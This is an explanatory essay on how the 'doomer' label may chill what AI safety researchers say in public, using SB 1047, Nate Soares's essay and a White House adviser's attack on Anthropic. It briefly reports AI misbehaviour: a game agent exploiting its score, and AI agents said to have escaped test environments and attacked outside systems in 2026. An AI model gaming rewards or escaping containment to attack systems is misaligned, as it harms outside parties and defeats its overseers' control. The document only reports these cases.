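# The chilling effect of the "doomer" label on AI safety researchers' public statements

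## The word "doomer" and how to recognise a chilling effect

In debates about artificial intelligence, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word is usually an insult, and few of the people it describes chose it. Many of them work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Since 2024, investors, company executives and White House officials have called such researchers, and companies that ask for regulation, doomers or fear-mongers. People who use these words generally think warnings of catastrophe are speculation and that acting on them would hold back a useful technology.

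If researchers respond to the "doomer" label by keeping their views to themselves, lawmakers and the public hear a milder account of AI's dangers than the one researchers believe. Lawyers call this silence a chilling effect. It is hard to prove, because people also go quiet when they sign contracts, face lawsuits, deliberately choose a softer message or change their minds. The relevant cases run from the fight over a California AI safety bill in 2024 to the autumn of 2026, and include a White House adviser's attack on the AI company Anthropic in October 2025.

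### Who counts as a doomer

People use the word "doomer" differently. Some reserve it for those whose p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, is 80% or more. Others apply it to anyone who thinks the problem deserves serious work, even if their p(doom) is 5%. Still others mean a particular circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. The word does not normally cover critics of the AI industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who reject the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

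"Doomer" therefore covers at least three views. Some people think extinction is plausible enough to act on, though they don't expect it. Some think it likely, and others think it nearly certain if companies go on building AI as they do now. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, proposed separate names for people with different estimates. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists them: "AGI risk fractionalists" put the probability under 2%, the "AGI-wary" at around 2 to 20%, the "AGI-alarmed" at around 20 to 80%, and the "AGI-grim" above 80%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) None of these names caught on. "Doomer" also doesn't separate a person's forecast from the policy they favour. Bensinger wanted separate terms for what people think should happen, since someone at 10% may want a halt to AGI and someone at 40%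 may want to build it carefully.

Two people who give the same probability of doom may still disagree. "Doom" often means existential risk, which includes both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The online essay *stop talking about p doom* points out that this lets people misunderstand each other. One person's 30% may be the chance that everyone dies, while another's may be the chance that people survive but no longer decide anything important.

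A researcher who would publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and call for testing risks being called a "doomer", just like one who would put it at 95% and call for an immediate stop. If the label carries a penalty, the moderate faces about the same penalty for speaking as the extremist, and has less reason to think that speaking is worthwhile.

By 2023 the word was common on Twitter, mostly among people who rejected the argument. Staff at some AI safety organisations in Berkeley also used it among themselves, as shorthand and without contempt. In 2024 it reached Washington. That March, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity. The article's targets were Paul Christiano, a researcher then in line for a post at the government's new AI Safety Institute; the RAND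 Corporation, a research organisation that had worked on President Biden's executive order on AI; and a report for the State Department that compared the threat from AI to nuclear weapons. It tied all of them to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and a major funder of AI safety work. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the State Department report, had said he was not an effective altruist, but The Daily Beast argued that his years on an online forum and an earlier collaboration with MIRI suggested he shared many of the movement's views.

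Christiano's case shows how much detail the word "doomer" can leave out. In an April 2023 tweet, he estimated a 50% chance of doom once AI systems reach human-level intelligence, a condition that has nothing to do with consciousness. In April 2024, the government announced that he was one of five people joining the leadership team of the US AI Safety Institute. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline and shortened his estimate to a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* passed on an Ars Technica story, which reported a fear that the appointment might encourage "non-scientific thinking". NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the institute, introduced him by his research. It said he had run the language model alignment team at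 OpenAI, pioneered a standard method for training models on human feedback, and started a programme of independent tests for the most capable models.

Christiano got the job anyway, so the label does not always end a career. Other researchers might still have read those headlines and decided to keep their own estimates private.

### What counts as a chilling effect

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the term to a 1951 article by the law professor Paul Freund and to a series of Supreme Court cases in the late 1950s and 1960s, several of them about anti-communist laws. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court worried that if critics of officials had to prove every factual claim or face ruinous libel damages, they would hold back even true criticism. Schauer (1978) later developed the standard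 theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, which treats a chilling effect as a form of deterrence. A person weighs the likelihood and severity of punishment (a fine, prison, a lawsuit, the loss of a government benefit) and decides not to speak. Unlike ordinary legal deterrence, a chilling effect suppresses lawful speech. The speaker may even know the speech is lawful and still fear that a court will get it wrong.

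Speakers fear private reactions, such as being called a doomer, as well as fines and lawsuits. In *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, Youn (2013) lists these reactions as criticism, harassment, protests, boycotts, retaliation at work and violence. Youn warns against treating all of them as wrongs that courts should put right, because the reaction may be lawful speech too. An investor who mocks a safety researcher is exercising the same freedom as the researcher. "Chilling effect" here therefore describes what happens to speech and leaves open whether the critic did anything improper. This changes somewhat when the critic is a government official, who may have power over contracts and rules.

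American courts have considered a chill caused by an official label. The law review article *Chill* compares two Supreme Court cases. In *Laird v. Tatum*, people who objected to army surveillance of domestic groups said that it inhibited them, but the Court ruled that they could not sue because a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough. In *Meese v. Keene*, the Justice Department had labelled three foreign films "political propaganda". An elected official who wanted to show them argued that the label would damage his reputation and his chances of re-election. The Court let him sue because, unlike the objectors in *Laird*, he had shown a specific harm beyond a subjective chill, though it went on to uphold the law.

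Penney thinks the deterrence theory is too narrow because fear of a penalty produces speech that fits what people take to be the accepted norm, as well as silence. This matters for AI because researchers seldom stop talking altogether. One who privately worries about extinction may talk publicly about cyberattacks, or "risks and benefits", without listeners noticing that anything is missing. The definition of self-censorship therefore has to include softening a belief as well as omitting it.

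Public statements can also become milder through strategic moderation or an honest change of mind. In strategic moderation, speakers choose the milder version because they think it will persuade better. For example, a researcher who believes the risk of catastrophe is 30% might talk to a senator about bioweapons because the senator already cares about them. After an honest change of mind, the researcher might think the risk is 3%, and the milder statement accurately reflects that belief.

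It can also be hard to tell whether a researcher softens a statement out of strategy or fear. Someone may avoid the word "extinction" because the listener will think "doomer" and stop listening. The label then changes what they say by making the plain version less persuasive, though they may not be afraid. Anonymity helps to distinguish the two motives, because a frightened researcher should speak more plainly when nobody can trace the remark. A researcher who is being strategic has no reason to, since the softer message still works better on the same audience.

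A convincing case of chill has three marks:

1. **A gap between private belief and public statement.** The person believes something alarming and says something milder, or nothing.
2. **An expected cost from the label.** The person thinks that speaking plainly will lose them a job, a grant, a meeting or their standing among colleagues. Nobody has to impose the cost for the expectation to work.
3. **A change in speech when that cost changes, while other causes stay fixed.** The person spoke more freely before the attack than after it, or speaks more freely where the label does no harm.

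The third is the hardest to find because several things usually change at once. An attack on safety researchers may come in the same month as a model release, a lawsuit or an election. The table lists the main rival explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| Rival explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest change of mind | Anonymous estimates fall along with public ones |
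| Strategic moderation | The soft version survives anonymity; the speaker can say whom it is meant to persuade |
| Contract or legal threat | Silence begins when the person signs or receives the document, and covers its subject only |
| Employer's policy or commercial interest | Staff go quiet together; those who leave speak up |
| Different people in the news | The same individuals, followed over time, talk as before |
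| Different questions | Answers change with the interviewer's topic, and change back |

### An invented example with numbers

In this invented example, 40 of 100 AI researchers privately think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%. When journalists ask all 100 what they think, 24 of the 40 say so publicly and the other 16 give a vaguer answer. Then a prominent politician attacks "doomers". A year later, only 12 researchers publicly express that view.

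The number of voices the public hears is the number of people who hold the view, multiplied by the share of them who are asked and the share of those who answer frankly. Several combinations of these numbers give 12, so the attack may not have silenced half the speakers, even though it appears to have done so.

| | Hold the view | Share whom journalists ask | Share who answer frankly | Voices in public |
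|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40 | 100% | 60% | 24 |
| After: fear | 40 | 100% | 30% | 12 |
| After: reassuring evidence | 20 | 100% | 60% | 12 |
| After: fewer interviews | 40 | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| After: some of each | 32 | 75% | 50% | 12 |

With reassuring evidence, 20 people have stopped believing in the danger, perhaps because a safety technique has worked better than expected, and the rest are as candid as ever. With fewer interviews, the researchers haven't changed, but editors have moved on to the economics of AI and call half as many safety people. In the last row, everything has shifted a little. If frankness had stayed at 60% there, about 14 people would have spoken instead of 12, so by that estimate fear explains two or three of the twelve missing voices.

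An anonymous survey before and after the attack would separate the rows about belief from the rows about candour, showing 40 and 40 under fear, and 40 and 20 under reassuring evidence. It would not separate fear from strategic moderation, because 12 people who decided that a calmer message works better would produce the same figures as 12 frightened ones. Telling those two apart requires knowing what the 12 expected to happen to them.

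A comparison group would help too. Suppose another 100 researchers work in a country where nobody uses the word, and they also had 24 public voices at the start but only 20 a year later. That group lost four voices without any attack, presumably because of news that reached everyone. If the first group would have lost four anyway, the attack accounts for the other eight. This estimate depends on the two groups being otherwise similar, which they may not be. If word of the attack travelled, it may also have discouraged some of the comparison group from speaking, which would make eight an underestimate.

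### How one study measured self-censorship

Researchers in other fields have tried to do this with real people. The closest model is *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008), a study of American health researchers who came under political attack. Joanna Kempner, a sociologist at Rutgers University, had the unusual advantage of a list of the targets.

The attack began in July 2003, when Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of the grants examined sexual behaviour. The amendment lost by two votes. In October, members of Congress asked the NIH director to justify ten grants, but a committee staffer then mistakenly sent the agency a different list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written that list. The NIH reviewed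 every grant, found all of them scientifically sound, and withdrew no money.

Between October 2005 and June 2006, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers for about an hour each, asking open-ended questions about how the controversy had changed their work. She used their answers to write a questionnaire, which she sent to all 162 people named in the controversy. Eighty-two (51%) completed it.

About half of them (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. Another 17% had dropped studies or let them lapse, and a further 7% had recast them to look less sensitive. Four people changed careers over it. Two moved to jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

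Seventy-one per cent of the researchers agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 54% had felt nervous, fearful or even paranoid, yet only 34% thought that their own chances of NIH money had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected to keep their funding because they had censored their own applications. Someone who looked only at grants would therefore have missed the chilling effect.

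The attack also had the opposite effect on some people. Ten per cent felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called it a badge of honour. But even the proud ones cleaned up their applications, and neither tenure, seniority nor gender clearly predicted how people would respond. In the invented example, a net loss of 12 voices might therefore be 16 people falling silent and four speaking up for the first time.

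The evidence that speaking was risky is strong, since the threat was public and aimed at named grants. The evidence of a gap between belief and statement is fairly good, because many respondents described doing the same research under a blander name. The evidence is weakest on the third mark, whether the controversy caused the change. Kempner had no measurements from before 2003 and no comparison group, and she was asking people to recall events from two or three years earlier. She relied on their own account of why they had changed, and counted a silence as self-censorship only if the person blamed the controversy. She says the study cannot demonstrate cause.

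Of the 162 people in the sample, 80 did not answer. Three people refused to take part because they feared that a court might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk, and Kempner concludes that the bias could run either way. The true rate among all 162 was between about 26%, if none of the 80 had censored their wording, and about 75%, if all of them had. Even 26% is a lot for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant.

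The comparison with AI has limits. Health researchers depended on one funder, which answered to the politicians who were complaining. AI safety researchers can often get money from philanthropists who share their worries, and from companies that employ them because of those worries. In some of those circles, it is awkward to admit to a low p(doom). A researcher may feel pressure to sound calmer in Washington and more worried at work, so if their public and private statements differ, the private one may not be their true view.

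*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* asked about self-censorship on a set of controversial conclusions one at a time, instead of asking a vague general question about feeling free to speak. Conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every conclusion, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.35. A survey of AI safety researchers could likewise ask separately about extinction, loss of control, and a halt to development, since a researcher may speak freely about one and avoid another.

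Another method looks at changes in behaviour, so it doesn't depend on people admitting that they censored themselves. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book by Penney, describes a study of how people used Wikipedia around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance. The perceived risk of reading certain articles jumped on a known date, and the study found clear signs that readers had been holding back. An attack on "doomers" also has a date, but researchers have far less data on its effects than Wikipedia's traffic provides, because a few hundred people give a few hundred interviews, each of them different.

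### An old question in AI safety

AI researchers raised the problem before the word "doomer" reached politics. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, lists damage to honest discussion among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. Critch and Krueger feared that people and institutions would fail to assess the danger together because it had become too difficult to talk about.

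They described four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could make the subject seem inflammatory. The subject could become attached to a political party, as climate change has in the United States. Researchers could stop sharing ideas for fear of spreading dangerous information. And the topic could come to seem like science fiction. On politics, they cited Brysse and colleagues, who argued that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. This is close to a chilling effect, though the evidence in climate science was much better than in AI safety.

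Critch and Krueger wanted someone to track whether people in the field felt able to speak frankly, among colleagues and in public, about what they thought AI might do. They had no technical research to propose on this and thought social science might help.

Critics are not responsible for all of the caution in safety researchers' public statements. If researchers make confident predictions that fail, people will take the next warning less seriously, and a researcher who then speaks more cautiously is responding to a real loss of credibility. Criticism should make people drop bad arguments, but the word "doomer" can also make them drop good ones, which is a different problem.

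### Why the silent are hard to count

There is no record of the articles researchers decide not to write, the questions they dodge or the conferences they skip. The usual way to find out is to ask them, but those with the most to fear are the most likely to refuse, as three of the health researchers did. Some will not trust a promise of anonymity, and in a small field a few details can identify a person.

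People who say they feel silenced are not entirely silent, and they may be wrong about why they held back. "I kept quiet because they would have called me a doomer" is a more flattering explanation than "I was not sure of my argument", and someone may sincerely believe the first when the second is closer to the truth. Claims about colleagues are even weaker evidence, because ten researchers who each report that many others are afraid to speak may all have the same three people in mind.

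Softened speech is hard to detect because people leave less evidence as they get better at it. Kempner could not use a keyword search to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because the researchers had removed the keywords. Similarly, if AI researchers replaced "extinction" with "severe risks" in their papers, a word count would show the change but not whether they made it out of fear, out of tact, or because they had become less worried.

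A survey of AI safety researchers would also miss any graduate students who saw what happened to Christiano and picked another subject. Kempner knew her own study had a similar gap, since it covered only people successful enough to hold an NIH grant. But she could use the politicians' list of 162 names to calculate proportions. Nobody has drawn up such a list of the people whom the word "doomer" might have put off.

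## What safety advocates told lawmakers around California's SB 1047

People used the word "doomer" in the 2024 fight over California's Senate Bill 1047. That fight is better documented than most because the bill's drafts and the letters about it are available to anyone, and some of the people involved later argued in public over whether advocates had told lawmakers what they really feared.

### What the bill required

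Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised a one-sentence statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organisation that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers.

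The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, or to costly modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish a version of it and be able to shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026, an outside auditor would check each company every year. Companies would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who warned the attorney general of a danger. If a violation killed someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for a repeat violation.

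The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, analysed the stricter draft of that March.

| | March 2024 draft | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Developer's main duty | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
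| Certification | Under penalty of perjury, to a new state division | Signed statement to the attorney general |
| Harms named | Mass-casualty weapons; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, or from a model acting criminally on its own; comparable threats | The same, with mass casualties added to the cyberattack and lone-model cases |

Neither list includes extinction. The harm from a model acting on its own comes closest to the loss of control that many safety researchers fear.

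### The attack and the veto

The loudest opposition came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported Andreessen Horowitz's argument that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (open-source models are ones anyone can download and modify). The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun also opposed it. Critics found the language vague and thought the law should govern uses of AI instead of the models. They also feared that developers would be held responsible for what their customers did, and that only the richest companies could bear the cost. Yacine Jernite of the open-source AI platform Hugging Face supported the aim of making developers accountable, but pointed out that public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models.

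Someone who took catastrophic risk seriously could make any of these objections. Parts of the campaign against the bill were less careful. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused a16z of repeating the false claims that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be misused and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. Wiener had explained that the rule covered only models still in the developer's possession.

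Other opponents criticized the bill's supporters. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* described almost all the groups then working on AI policy as "led by doomers", and called Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, the driving force behind the bill. The newsletter From the New World called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things". In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner at the firm, complained that legislators had focused on "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety".

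Some Democrats in Congress made a politer version of the same complaint. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", such as misinformation and discrimination. Eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

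In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. He wrote that, whatever one thought of "Terminator" risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He pointed to engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He described the bill fairly, but in responding to people who mocked the fear that had led some of his allies to the subject, he also publicly disavowed that fear.

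The bill's sponsors made similar arguments. Hendrycks stressed national security and said investors would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice hadn't expected such strong opposition, because the group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". Despite this moderation, critics called the bill a doomer project because of the people and money behind it, which different wording could not have changed.

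Both houses passed the bill in late August, by roughly three to one. According to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic account on the blog Astral Codex Ten that relies on anonymous supporters, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic came to support it after amendments.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The blog Astral Codex Ten called his reasons a pretext and blamed wealthy donors who had lobbied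 against the bill. Either way, there is little sign that the "doomer" label led to the veto.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, he ordered state agencies to draft new recommendations. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that these were to include the "kill switch" Newsom had vetoed.

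### Soares's case for courage

One explanation for the bill's defeat was that it had been slightly too controversial. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that people who understood the danger, especially those working on policy in Washington, were being "too cowardly" in the content of what they said. He thought a speaker could be polite, admit that the listener might disagree, and still name the problem.

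Soares's main story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. They feared that AI systems would start improving themselves and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would wipe humanity out. They thought this could begin in as little as three years.

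Soares used this story to argue that some people who worry the race to superintelligence could kill everyone talk about AI-assisted bioweapons instead, because they expect their larger worry to sound strange. He thought they were often wrong about that, since the official at the dinner had been ready for the larger worry. He also thought they tested it badly, by raising extinction with visible embarrassment and then blaming the idea for the poor reception.

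Soares thought listeners notice when advocates who fear extinction talk about lesser concerns instead. If the people who wrote SB 1047 really believed that everyone might die, a politician would wonder why they were asking for annual reports and look for another motive. Soares believed this had happened. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. To Soares, both were responding to what looked like an attempt to control an ordinary young industry. He thought the real worry therefore went unheard, and advocates used up meetings and credibility they would need when they came back to talk about extinction.

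Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. He summarized the resulting bill as "more-or-less" requiring annual safety reports, which understates its audits, shutdown rule and penalties. But he was right that a legislator could read the whole bill without learning that some of its supporters feared human extinction.

His other evidence came from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky, which was about to be published. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly.

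Soares wrote this while promoting the book, and encouraged readers to order it. He could not name the official or share everything about such dinners. The endorsements came from people who had agreed to read the book and then chosen to be quoted, so they are weak evidence of how a typical legislator would react to its argument.

### What his critics answered

The sharpest replies came from other people who worry about AI. Soares had posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and several commenters agreed that advocates should say what they believe but doubted his account of SB 1047.

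One critic of Soares argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and would have had fewer supporters, and that the companies and investors who had lobbied against it would surely not have switched sides because it was tougher. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill built openly around extinction, not the same bill with harsher rules. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. His critic thought SB 1047 was worth passing as written because it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Soares thought its effect on the debate had been somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because it implied that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously.

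Advocates may also hedge because they are sincerely uncertain. Soares complained that they mumble about whether the risk is 25% or 90% when they could simply say that the race is reckless and should stop. A commenter at the 25% end replied that many ways of stopping might make things worse, and compared the slogan to that of Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to end without asking what would replace it. But the same commenter conceded that some people let their doubts about a particular plan hide their wish that companies weren't doing this at all. The commenter admitted having done this and was trying to state the wish more often.

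Another objection was that the dinner gave evidence about which beliefs some politicians are receptive to, but not about how confidently to voice them. The official had agreed that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but nobody at the table had tried making the same claim in two different manners. The critic added that people who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. Soares answered that "extreme risks" is a phrase for unlikely events, and that saying something when asked is easier than writing it into a bill.

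In a footnote, Soares included the most important qualification, which came from the friend who had helped draft SB 1047. The book's endorsements had begun to change the friend's view of what people in Washington would accept, but the friend cautioned that courage working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023, when the drafters had to choose. A commenter thought attitudes had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares disagreed, saying that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023.

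A former PauseAI organiser's experience gives some support to Soares. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, had tried recruiting people through other worries, hoping they would later come to worry about extinction. Its appeal to a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art got no response. The organiser concluded that extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI did. This was one campaign aimed at the public, and a senator's staff may react differently, but it suggests that advocates can overestimate the appeal of the safer topic.

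### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which *Pirate Wires* had also listed among the doomer-led groups, is a useful comparison because it lobbied Congress openly. It was founded in June 2023, and its tax status let it campaign for particular laws. It told lawmakers that it wanted binding rules to prevent catastrophe. In a May 2025 fundraising appeal, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 meetings between its staff and congressional offices.

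The group's model law would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if an audit fell short. It would also have given the government emergency powers over an AI that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Green-Lowe's concerns included an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Even this group held something back. Green-Lowe wrote that an enforceable worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits. But raising a ban or pause with congressional staff tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while audits brought respectful interest and invitations to return, so he asked for audits. He said this was as far as he could go without losing his audience. Soares had a different impression of Washington, but his official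 had agreed about the danger, whereas Green-Lowe's staffers had balked at a remedy. Both accounts can be true, because someone can fear superintelligence and still think a worldwide ban is hopeless.

By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and monthly costs of about $133,000. Green-Lowe warned that without new money it would have to lay off its whole staff at the end of the month. In 2024 some donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 the major funders of AI safety turned him down. He said none had offered a specific criticism of the work. Some thought other projects were more promising, some no longer saw politics as a good way to improve AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money.

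This is one party's account, written to raise money, and the funders may have had reasons they didn't share with him. A commenter who worked in government relations offered another possible explanation, that a campaign to tie advocacy groups to their donors in the press had made it riskier for prominent people to fund work on federal policy. The commenter didn't know whether this had influenced any of the decisions. If it had, the attacks would have silenced an advocate by frightening his funders. Green-Lowe believed that press coverage had become friendlier and focused less on who was paying. A second commenter suspected that big funders with ties to AI companies were reluctant to support anything that might slow those companies down, but wasn't confident that this explained the refusals.

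### How much of the softening was fear

The evidence that someone held back their beliefs in public is clearest for Green-Lowe, who explained in writing why he asked for less than he thought best. The dinner guests probably also held back, though the only evidence is Soares's account. The case of SB 1047's drafters is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety had publicly warned of "extinction" a year before the vote, so it was hardly hiding its belief, but it left that belief out of a bill that needed votes from people who didn't share it.

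The advocates usually feared political consequences. Soares's friend worried that the bill would fail, and Green-Lowe worried about losing the meeting. Neither account includes an advocate who expected that saying "extinction" to a lawmaker would damage their reputation or lose them a job or a grant, so both cases look like strategic moderation.

The timing also counts against the idea that the 2024 attacks frightened the drafters into milder language. The March draft, which predates a16z's and Y Combinator's public letters of that summer, already listed nearly the same harms as the final text. The drafters may have anticipated ridicule, but the campaign can't have caused a choice they had already made. It can explain Wiener's August letter, where he answered the insult by distancing the bill from existential risk. Even there, the bill's text supported him, and the letter doesn't show what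 he privately thought about extinction.

The dinner is the closest example here to a test of whether people speak more frankly in private. A frank remark was unlikely to reach the newspapers, but the guests still chose the mild example, so fear of a public label is a poor explanation. They may have thought the mild example would be more persuasive, or feared looking foolish to the one powerful person in the room.

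Soares suspected that people mistake their own fear for strategy. They feel uncomfortable at the thought of saying something radical and take the discomfort as a sign that it would go badly. If he is right, some of what advocates sincerely call strategy is fear, and asking them won't reveal which it is. He reported that the dinner guests were surprised by the official's answer and spoke more plainly at later meetings. That change fits either motive, since a strategist who had misjudged the audience and a nervous person who had just been reassured would both speak more plainly.

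Advocates seem to have softened their message around SB 1047 mostly as a strategy, based on a guess about lawmakers that may have been too pessimistic. Fear of the label probably played some part, but the main evidence for this is Soares's account of other people. The members of Congress who praised his book in private but said nothing in public fit a chilling effect better than the advocates do, since politicians have obvious reasons to avoid being linked to a book that predicts the end of humanity. They may also have praised it out of politeness to an author they had just met.

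## The White House adviser's attack on Anthropic in October 2025

Soares wanted people who feared AI to say so plainly. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, did something close to that. He told a conference that he was "deeply afraid" of the technology his company was building, and published the speech. A day later, a White House adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. The company's leaders kept writing about AI, so readers can compare what they said before the accusation, under pressure, and months later.

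### The speech and the replies

Clark gave the speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and posted the text in his newsletter on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that with AI, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature", and that some people are spending huge sums to convince everyone it is just clothes.

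Clark worried mainly about control. He argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that the systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable. He recalled a boat-racing game from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI. Their AI player was trained to get a high score, so it ignored the finishing line and drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire. Clark thought a chatbot trained to seem helpful posed the same problem. He also pointed to tests of Anthropic's latest model, which sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI. He found this frightening whether or not the model was conscious, because nobody could fully explain or predict its behaviour.

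Clark also worried that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. They already wrote some of the code used to train new models, and he couldn't rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how its successor should be designed.

His proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to unions, religious leaders and the public, and he encouraged people to demand data from the companies about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He thought AI could be made safe but said success wasn't certain. He also urged others in the field to be more honest about their feelings.

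David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shared the essay on X on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, and Sacks had already spoken of a "doomer industrial complex".

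Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quoted him saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, then criticised what he called an "AI safety industrial complex". He asked safety organisations how many of their employees had a p(doom) below 10%, and said it was hard to trust policy work with an ideology behind it.

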